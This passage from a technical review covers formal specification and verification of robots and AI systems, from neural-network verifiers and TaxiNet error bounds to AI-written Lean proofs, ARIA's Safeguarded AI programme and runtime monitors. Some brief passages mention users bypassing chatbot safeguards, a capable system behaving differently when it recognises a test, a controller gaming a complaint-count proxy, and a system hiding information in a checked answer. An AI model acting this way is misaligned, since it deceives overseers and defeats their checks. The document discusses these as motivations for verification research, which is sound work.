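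In 2017, the proof about "strong right" took more than five hours. The researchers checked ten requirements. The program ran out of time on one. On another, it found an input for which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. A third required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement needed changing.

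Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The 2026 competition included 186 cases built from the same ten requirements, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three programs settled every case, proving the requirement in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47, and many of the proofs took the winning program about 2 seconds. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second in the whole competition. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

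These methods would suit a learned planner in the delivery robot, which receives facts such as "person, 1.4 m, ahead". But they assume those facts are correct, just as a proof about ACAS Xu assumes that the distance to the other aircraft is correct.

### How far verifiers reach with images

The competition also covers image networks, where most requirements are forms of local robustness. These are the results of the overall winner, a program called α,β-CROWN:

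| Network | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for comparison | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify, though some of its cases allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winner left 77 of their cases unsettled. Transformers matter here because many recent robot models use them.

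Another program reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result is hard to trust because the people who set the cases had removed most of those with known counterexamples. If the program had wrongly answered "proved" every time, its errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

The YOLO requirement comes closest to what a robot needs. Under any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes must still identify the same object with enough confidence. But the images are only 52 pixels square, and the network is a much smaller version of the original. The organisers and participants also choose cases to compare programs, often leaving out the easy ones, so these figures don't show what share of a typical network's behaviour a team could verify.

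### Requirements on the objects a network reports

Bensalem and colleagues ignore the pixels and write requirements about what the network reports. One of their examples is a car that parks itself in a car park where people are walking about. With shortened names, the main requirement on its detector is

∀y ((pedestrian(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ X) → ∃z (reported_pedestrian(z) ∧ |position(z) − position(y)| ≤ ε))

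Here y ranges over objects in the real world and z over objects the network reports. For every real pedestrian within X metres, the network must report a pedestrian in almost the same place.

This formula does require the system to detect people, without defining a person in terms of pixels. To check it, someone has to know where the real pedestrians are. Testers can label recordings by hand or fit volunteers with position trackers, but a car in service can't check the formula because it doesn't know about the pedestrians it missed.

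The formula also has gaps. A detector that reports pedestrians everywhere satisfies it, but a car relying on that detector would never move, so a second requirement is needed to limit false reports. Two people standing close together can also share a single report, so a planner that relies on the number of people could still have the wrong count. Requiring one report per person would fix this.

In the same example, the rule about traffic lights uses the predicate sensed(red_light), so it refers to what the perception system reports instead of the light itself. If the camera never detects a red light, the car satisfies the rule even when it drives through that light. The rule may be a fair requirement for the team that writes the planner, but someone else must then be responsible for detecting the light.

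Since a single missed frame may do no harm, Bensalem and colleagues also specify that a detector should not miss an object more than once in X frames. Their formula requires that whenever the current frame contains a miss, the previous X − 1 frames must all be correct. This is stricter than the English version. The formula fails if the detector misses one pedestrian in one frame and a different pedestrian in the next, although it has missed neither of them twice. It also fails if the first frame contains a miss, because there are no earlier frames to be correct. Both differences make the formula more cautious, but a supplier who had agreed to the English version might object.

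### From a rule about the whole system to a limit on error

Seshia describes tests of an emergency braking system in which one misclassified image did not matter and another was a hazard. He recommends starting with a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as G(distance > Δ), which refers to neither pixels nor the network, and working out from it which errors the vehicle can tolerate.

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, is simple enough for a person to do this by hand. A camera on an aircraft's right wing films the runway, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

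*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a steering rule for an aircraft of this kind:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where φ is the steering angle, p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres, and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose that the estimate of p is always wrong by e metres and the estimate of θ by h degrees. The aircraft settles where it rolls straight ahead, so its true heading error and its steering angle are both zero. If its true distance from the centreline is then d,

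0.74(d + e) + 0.44h = 0, so d = −e − 0.59h

To keep d within 1.5 m, the network's errors must therefore satisfy |e| + 0.59|h| ≤ 1.5. Constant errors of 0.9 m and 1° narrowly meet this limit, since 0.9 + 0.59 × 1 = 1.49. A tester can check the limit by comparing the network's estimates with readings from an accurate position sensor, without defining a centreline in pixels.

The calculation covers only constant errors. An error that changes sign at a bad moment could push the aircraft further out, so a proof has to consider every sequence of errors within the limit. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does something similar by letting the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong and then computing the assumptions about them that would keep the aircraft safe.

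A real network may not stay within such limits. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found starting positions from which the network steered a simulated aircraft off the runway. One cause was that the camera, mounted on the right wing, captures more of the runway when the aircraft is on one side of the centreline than on the other. An assumption about perception that fails is of little use for judging how dangerous the aircraft is.

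Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, instead calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far. They measure how often the network gives each possible estimate when the aircraft is in each position, then combine these frequencies with a model of the steering and the aircraft's movement. They do this separately for bright and dark conditions because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give about 73%, which would misstate the accuracy in both conditions.

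### Five misses in a row

An average error rate can also hide runs of consecutive errors. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses a person in 1% of frames and the camera takes 20 frames a second. Five misses in a row last 0.25 s, which is longer than the 0.2 s that the robot's design allows for perception.

If the misses are independent, the probability that the first five frames of an encounter are all misses is

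0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. The detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but the probability becomes

0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

A robot that meets 300 people a day would have such a failure about once in 90,000 years with independent misses, and about twice a day with the clustered misses. Both detectors are right in 99% of frames, so both would meet a requirement of 99% accuracy.

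It is more realistic to assume that errors cluster, because whatever makes a person hard to recognise, such as poor light or an unusual coat, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. The difference between bright and dark images in TaxiNet's results also suggests clustering. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian for more than five seconds.

Watson and colleagues address part of this problem by treating bright and dark conditions separately. Within each condition, however, their model draws a new estimate at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's true position and heading. If a shadow across the centreline causes the same error for three seconds, the model treats the errors at each step as independent and can greatly underestimate the probability of a long run of errors.

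A better requirement would limit runs of missed frames directly. For example, the detector may miss a person for five frames in a row in at most one encounter in a million. Supporting that limit takes 3 million encounters without such a run, or about 100 days for a fleet of a hundred robots. If the limit has to hold separately in each of ten conditions, such as rain, dusk and crowds, the same fleet needs nearly three years, even if the conditions are equally common.

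### Modelling the camera

Another approach is to build a model of the camera and prove properties of the complete loop from image to movement. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small network to generate the image a camera would take from a given position. A few extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. The verifier can then cover every image the network could generate within a stated range of conditions, and that range is much easier to interpret than a limit on pixel changes.

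The test case was a car that brakes for an obstacle. In a greyscale version of the problem, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the possible starting states undecided. With the same camera model, the new method decided all of them, either by a proof or by a failing run. In a colour version that nobody had verified before, it decided over 80% using the new camera model.

As Akinwande and colleagues say, the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the camera model is faithful. If the model leaves out low sun on a wet road, the proof doesn't cover that case. The approach replaces the problem of defining a car with the problem of checking that the model can generate every image the camera might produce. Engineers can at least compare the generated images with real ones, although no finite comparison can show that the model covers them all.

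Some teams combine several of these methods. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the loop that steers it.

### Models that go from images to actions

In the systems described so far, perception produces output that people can read, such as a list of pedestrians or a distance from the centreline. *MANGO* (2026) describes a newer design for robots, the vision-language-action model, in which a single model takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and readings of the robot's own position, and produces movements. Some recent driving software also turns images into steering commands without a readable intermediate step.

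The formula about reported pedestrians can't be applied to such a model, because the model doesn't have to report any. Engineers can't allot 0.2 s to perception and 0.05 s to planning, because the model has no boundary between the two. Accidents are also harder to explain. The investigators of the Tempe crash could see from the software's records how it had classified the pedestrian at each moment. A model that outputs only movements leaves no such record, so it is hard to tell whether it failed to detect a person or detected the person and responded badly.

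Engineers can still set two kinds of requirement: that a small change to the image should change the steering angle only slightly, and that the whole robot should keep its distance from people. Proving that a system meets either one is hard. The competition's transformers were already difficult to verify with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and robot models can have billions.

In much recent work on these models, "verification" therefore means something weaker than proof. In *Do What You Say* (2025), a robot model proposes ten sequences of actions, a simulator plays out each one, and a second AI model judges from the resulting images whether the robot has done its task. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network to score how well a proposed action matches the instruction, and the robot carries out an action chosen by score.

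*Pre-VLA* (2026) checks proposed actions before the robot carries them out. In simulated tasks, its learned filter classified 95% of them correctly and let through 2% of the invalid ones. That would usefully reduce errors, but the filter is itself a learned component that relies on images. If poor light causes it to let one bad action through, it may well let the next one through too. Each check also takes about 184 milliseconds, more than a third of the time available for the delivery robot to stop.

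Other researchers are bringing explicit requirements back. *MANGO* automatically generates test oracles, which are programs that decide whether a robot passed a test. *STeP* (2026) uses signal temporal logic to specify the actions that vision-language models generate. The model could also write a short program that calls functions such as "detect objects" or "grasp". *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that people can read and correct such a program, and lists formally verifying it as future work. The detector that the program calls would still need its own specification.

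### Whether rules for the whole system are enough

If Seshia is right to start with the whole vehicle, we can mostly state the goal without specifying perception. Everybody wants the robot to follow the rule that it must stay at least 0.5 m from people, and an observer with a tape measure can tell whether it has. It is sometimes unclear whether something is a person, such as when somebody is hidden under a large costume, but people can usually settle these cases by looking.

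A rule such as "the robot must not hit anyone" is a much weaker basis for assurance, because on its own it can be checked only by testing the whole robot. To divide the problem, a team needs to state how often, for how long and in what conditions perception may fail. Suppliers need that statement too, because a camera maker can't work out what to build from the rule alone.

Perception can never be fully specified, because no list of conditions covers everything a camera might encounter. But a safety argument needs only a limit on the errors that matter in the conditions where the robot is allowed to work. The taxiing calculation produced such a limit in a few lines. The limit doesn't cover conditions nobody thought to list, and a better formula won't change that.

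Engineers can make that gap smaller by requiring less of perception. The delivery robot could stop for anything solid within 2 m of its path, whether or not its software recognises a person. A laser scanner that measures distances can support that rule without a definition of "person", although it might miss glass doors, and the robot would also stop for cardboard boxes and potted plants. Some unnecessary stops are acceptable for a slow robot in a lobby. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so its designers still have to rely on a network to tell a bag from a child.

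## Proving that a system meets its specification, and proposals to require such proof

Once a team has formal requirements, stated assumptions and a limit on what the camera may miss, it can try to prove that its design meets the requirements. It can use model checking, in which a program searches every state the design can reach; theorem proving, in which the team writes a proof for a computer to check; or synthesis, in which a program builds the controller directly from the specification.

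### Model checking

Suppose the delivery robot must never drive with its parcel lid open: G ¬(driving ∧ lid_open). The software checks that the lid is closed before it sends the motor a start command, and the motor responds a moment later. A model checker begins with the parked robot, lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and soon finds this run:

| Step | Lid | Start command | Robot |
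|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed | None | Parked |
| 1 | Closed | Sent | Parked |
| 2 | Open | Sent | Parked |
| 3 | Open | Carried out | Driving |

A customer opened the lid between the check and the start. Testers could easily miss this because the gap is very short. The designers can fix it by locking the lid from when the software sends the command until the robot stops. The model then has only four reachable states: parked with the lid closed, parked with the lid open, about to start with the lid locked, and driving with the lid locked. None of them breaks the rule and no step leads to any other state, so the search proves the rule for runs of any length.

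This example is tiny, but a model with sixty yes-or-no variables can have about 10¹⁸ states. Model checkers can often handle this many by using one formula to represent a huge set of states. But speeds and distances can take any value in a range, so engineers have to divide the range into steps, which makes the model less accurate, or use another method.

### Theorem proving

Some properties cover infinitely many cases. For example, decompressing a compressed file should always return the original. Nobody can test every file, but a proof by induction covers them all. Suppose a simple compressor turns "aaaab" into "4a1b". The property holds for the empty file. If it holds for some file, it also holds after we add one letter to the front, because the compressor either raises the first count by one or starts a new count. Every file can be built from the empty file this way, so the property holds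 for every file.

For real programs, people write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program inside the assistant, called the kernel, checks every step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof without knowing or trusting its author, which matters a great deal once AI systems write the proofs.

### Synthesis

A synthesis program searches for a winning strategy in the realizability game. It starts with every state that obeys the rules and repeatedly removes those from which the robot cannot guarantee staying within the remaining set.

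Suppose each step of driving or waiting uses one unit of charge, and the robot must never run flat away from its charger. With one unit left and the charger two steps away, every move ends in a flat battery, so the program removes that state. In the next round it removes the state with two units left and three steps to go, because every move from there leads to a state it has already removed. The states that remain are those with at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. The finished controller may do anything that keeps the robot in one of these states, so it turns back when the units of charge equal the steps to the charger.

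If a person may block the robot for one step, the robot needs one more unit. If people may block it for as long as they like, the only states left are at the charger, and the robot never leaves.

A human designer would reject that controller even without a rule against it, but a synthesis program uses only the specification. Synthesis therefore removes mistakes in the design but makes gaps in the requirements more dangerous.

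### Certificates

Proofs about moving machines often rely on a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quick.

A barrier function is a certificate for safety. It assigns each state a number, with three conditions: the number is not negative at the start, it is negative in every unsafe state, and no permitted movement can take it below zero. Suppose the robot is driving straight towards somebody who is standing still, must stay at least 0.5 m away, and can brake at 4 m/s². A suitable function is

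h = distance − 0.5 − speed²/8

where speed²/8 is the braking distance. During braking, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed falls by 4 m/s every second. The rate of change of h is therefore

−speed + (2 × speed × 4)/8 = 0

If h is non-negative when the robot starts to brake, it stays non-negative, and the robot stops at least 0.5 m from the person. At 1 m/s, the robot has to start braking at least 0.625 m away. The check takes one line, but somebody first had to think of subtracting the braking distance. Without that term, h falls during braking and the check fails. The check also fails if the person walks towards the robot, so the certificate depends on the assumption that people stand still.

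When a neural network steers the machine, there may be no simple formula to guess as a certificate. Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, describes training a second network to serve as the certificate and then verifying it. The search for a certificate can still fail. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that in 2024 an AI model from Meta found Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system remains stable, for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms. Newer AI systems may do much better, but no certificate exists for a system that is unstable or unsafe.

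### What proof used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in Isabelle in 2009. The work took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann. That is roughly one and a half lines per working day. At the same rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and larger systems have tended to need more effort per line.

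Another landmark is CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation of source code into processor instructions preserves the program's meaning. Ammann gives figures of six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof for the project, whereas *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives three person-years and 42,000 lines, probably for an earlier stage. Either way, only a few organisations could afford this kind of work.

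Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which put verified flight-control software into vehicles including a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026).

### Proofs written by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof on paper took 129 pages. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the company had expected the work to take several years, but its AI agents finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

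Anthropic then repeated the task with 1,000 agents and described the result in November. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the second run took 28.7 hours and produced a proof a seventh as long. One lead agent divided the work among 999 others, with almost no human involvement. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being completed. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it 18 minutes before the end. The second run had a head start because Anthropic supplied the definitions, 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt.

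In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of checked Lean, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Mathematicians have been adding to this reference work since 2005, and it runs from university-level algebra to some of the most advanced results in algebra, geometry and number theory. The results build on one another, so the company was unsure at first whether the agents could keep them all consistent.

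No human could read proofs of this length, so people must rely on the kernel to check them. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in the summer of 2026. The usual defence is to run a proof through several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists on its *About* page a tool released in June 2026 that exports proofs and rechecks them separately.

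### Software that AI has verified

Projects measure size differently, so it is hard to say which is the largest piece of software that AI has verified. By number of statements, a strong candidate is Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, though it covers a textbook rather than a product in use. It translates the book, which is about programming and logic, from Rocq into Lean, with a proof that each translated statement matches the original. AI models completed 97% of the 1,276 statements on their own. People did the six hardest in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people alone would have needed more than two and a half years of work.

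Other projects are closer to ordinary software:

- Ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports writing none of the code.
- General-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, in Lean. It also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.
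- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes AI agents that examined three existing programs, wrote specifications for them and proved more than 1,200 theorems. They found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

None of these is comparable to seL4, whose 9,300 lines of working code don't include the proof. Still, the cost of proof has fallen greatly. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Bursuc and colleagues, which Ammann cites, AI models had to write a program from each specification alone and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and models have improved a great deal since.

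Verified code also runs in commercial products, and it need not be slow or written in a special way. SampCert, an Amazon privacy tool with over 12,000 lines of Lean proof, runs more than twice as fast as a standard alternative on one of its tasks, according to slides from the Lean FRO (2026). Microsoft is verifying parts of its main cryptography library in the form its engineers write them.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test of the verified program from the zlib project. Running the program on many generated inputs exposed a memory error of a kind that attackers often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem about compression was still true, but it did not cover the runtime.

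### Why mathematics is the easier case

A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and in mathematics the statement is usually short and undisputed. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's public library already contained this statement, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's agents had proved that exact statement. Even a theorem with an enormous proof can have a short statement. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American put the proof at up to 15,000 pages, but *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in a few lines of Lean. The definitions behind those lines are much longer, since they include 26 exceptional groups, but mathematicians agree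 on them.

The final statement also protects against mistakes in the intermediate steps. If an agent misdefines something halfway through the proof of Fermat's theorem, either the proof fails or the mistake doesn't affect the result. A robot's requirements have no higher-level statement to check them against. If somebody decides that a robot has 30 seconds to release a pinched arm, a proof assistant will accept that figure as readily as 3 seconds.

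TechRadar quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying the Fermat proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". A proof about the delivery robot would need assumptions about floors, brakes, cameras and people, and some of those assumptions will sometimes be false.

The successes in software follow the same pattern. The specification "decompressing returns the original" fits in a sentence. In the textbook translation, a program could generate every specification because the original text defined what a correct translation was. Syme's agents had no such guide and had to infer the specifications from existing programs. This is enough to find bugs, but an AI model can mistake a bug for intended behaviour, as the study of 903 faulty programs showed.

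AI has therefore made proof much easier, but it has not helped as much with the requirements and assumptions. A robot project that already has good ones gains a lot from this. The dressing robot's team would have gained much less, because it was still deciding what "timely" meant.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI systems. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that a system is safe. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

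Proponents of requiring proof argue that tests alone are not enough, because testers can always miss something. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

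They propose that three components together decide whether an AI system may act. For the delivery robot, these might be:

| Component | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what could happen after a proposed action | People within 5 m may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s |
| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | The chance of hitting anyone on a trip is below one in a million |
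| Verifier | Checks the action against the other two | A proof that the chance is at most one in two million |

The AI system proposes a route. If the verifier can establish that the risk is low enough, the robot takes the route. Otherwise, a simpler controller stops the robot. Nobody has to understand how the AI system chose the route, because the verifier checks only the proposal and its consequences. This avoids some of the difficulty of verifying the neural network itself.

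Each component can be more or less ambitious. A world model may be a simulator that nobody can inspect, a model that human experts have audited, or one that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. A specification may cover a few simple properties or everything people might want in every context. The verifier may produce a test score, a bound on the probability of failure or a complete proof, though Dalrymple and colleagues regard only the upper levels as strong guarantees. The term "guaranteed safe AI" therefore covers both a collision limit for a warehouse robot and a proof that a chatbot does no harm, and people who disagree about it often have different versions in mind.

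The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a safety proof for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot makes 20 decisions a second and ε is one in a million. Over ten seconds, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.98%, but over an hour, or 72,000 decisions, this bound falls to 93%.

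One response is to verify only the next few seconds of the robot's behavior and keep renewing the proof. Each renewal gives the robot fresh measurements and a chance to stop before an error does any harm. Renewal doesn't by itself reduce the total chance of error over an hour, because the model can still be wrong at any step.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) repeats Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 objection that a proof covers only a model of the world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50%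 to 40%.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The simulation would also need an accurate starting point, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

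Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. If we only need to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, a model that predicts only "below 50" is good enough, provided it is always right. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation, which means the model allows everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which would be inconvenient but not unsafe.

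This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it does not cover every harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into a human cell, which would not need to get in by itself. The check is sound only if biologists can reliably predict which proteins interact. Dalrymple and colleagues' own example, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, is more modest. Engineers could specify that with a list of forbidden sequences, but the list would not stop a new pathogen.

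The delivery robot is an easier case. If its world model assumes people can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, nobody has to simulate a human mind. A team can measure how fast people move in the lobby and can see what the guarantee leaves out, such as a child riding a scooter faster than that. But the more movement the model allows, the more often the robot has to stop, and if the model allowed every possible movement, the robot could never leave the depot.

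A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and useful, and adds that monitoring a system would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The second objection is weak, because a guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and somebody has to check them. The first is stronger, but it depends on the application. The formula for safe following distance is a sound model that engineers can use every day, but there is nothing comparable for the effects of a conversation.

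Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to keep the system safe. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety guarantee has to cover every course of events, while a dangerous plan has to work only once, along one of them. People may also be unable to audit the AI system's own model.

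### Harms that nobody can specify

Even a perfect world model would not specify which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a rule against false statements would not prohibit it. Its effect also depends on where the recipient posts it and who sees it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that terms such as "harm" are vague and that a system can exploit any simple substitute for them. For example, if a specification measures harm to lobby visitors by the number of complaints, a controller could satisfy it by driving so unpredictably that people avoid the lobby.

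Ammann considers the approach better suited to power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, and does not recommend it for chatbots. Ammann and Dickson disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Dickson expects formal methods to go on making cars and drones safer, and objects mainly to the promise of strong guarantees against the worst threats from AI. Ammann thinks that securing the infrastructure those threats would exploit could greatly limit the damage.

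Three of their other disagreements are more practical:

- **Whether AI will help in time.** Dickson expected AI to get better at proofs but saw little sign that it would solve the problems of modelling and specification before it became dangerous itself. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first half and don't settle the second.
- **Whether the proof belongs to this machine.** A buyer can check a proof about a design but cannot easily confirm that the machine on the bench matches it. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures, which work only if the buyer can also trust the hardware.
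- **Whether a clever system could hide something in an answer that passes the check.** Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. That suits some mathematical problems, but there are many acceptable routes across a lobby.

### How ARIA changed its programme

Safeguarded AI, for which ARIA set aside £59 million, was to be the largest public test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build the kind of "gatekeeper" that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped the results would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. The programme had three parts: mathematical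 tools, machine learning to use them, and applications. In April 2025, nine research teams were beginning work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had planned to give £18 million to a new organisation that would train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon do the job anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools, and the proofs of 2026 suggest this was a sound decision.

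ARIA then cancelled the second phase of physical applications. The agency's account of Ammann's programme gives a different reason. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chatbot. That made sense only if companies might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market, and ARIA concluded from events that they would not. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that go through it, and Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

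The programme turned to cybersecurity instead. In 2026 ARIA awarded £22 million to eight projects, with aims that include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android phones. The need was urgent because AI was making attacks cheaper, and software projects get results faster than physical ones. Software is also easier to specify. Ammann limits the goal to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", where engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker could do. This excludes attacks that involve deceiving employees, tampering with suppliers or measuring a chip's power use. The attacks he includes account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so stopping all of them would still leave most of the losses.

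ARIA plans to run the projects in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for independent experts to attack it, and one to review the results. The plan includes attacks on verified components because a specification may be incomplete and the proof's assumptions may fail in use, as they did with zlib.

ARIA cancelled the second phase before it began, citing the speed of AI progress and the politics of access, so the change of plan isn't evidence that physical guarantees don't work. But the programme hasn't shown that they do work, and it has moved to the area where its critics had the fewest doubts. Dickson's objections about physical systems remain largely untested. The abandoned hope for gatekeepers is a more direct setback, though for the proposal to require proof, not for the mathematics.

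Some evidence about physical systems may still come from the first-phase projects, which ARIA is allowing to finish. One team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how medicines move through it, and is now testing possible uses with companies. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

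## Monitoring and enforcing specifications during operation

Engineers cannot prove in advance what conditions a system will meet, such as whether a lobby floor will be dry, so they also use runtime monitors, which are programs that check a running system against its specification. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls runtime monitoring the only formal verification technique that can be used while a system is in service.

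### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor can be very small because, unlike a model checker, it follows only the current run. For the stopping rule, G(near → F[0,0.5 s] stopped), it needs only one timer. The timer starts when a person is near and the robot is moving, and it clears when the robot stops. If the timer reaches half a second and the robot is still moving, the robot has broken the rule. The timer keeps running if the person walks away, because the formula still requires the robot to stop within half a second.

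Suppose the monitor takes four readings a second:

| Time | Person near | Robot stopped | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | No | No | True for 0.00 |
| 0.25 s | Yes | No | Not yet known for 0.25 |
| 0.50 s | Yes | Yes | True for 0.25 and 0.50 |
| 0.75 s | Yes | No | Not yet known for 0.75 |
| 1.00 s | Yes | No | Not yet known for 0.75 and 1.00 |
| 1.25 s | Yes | No | **False for 0.75**; not yet known for 1.00 and 1.25 |

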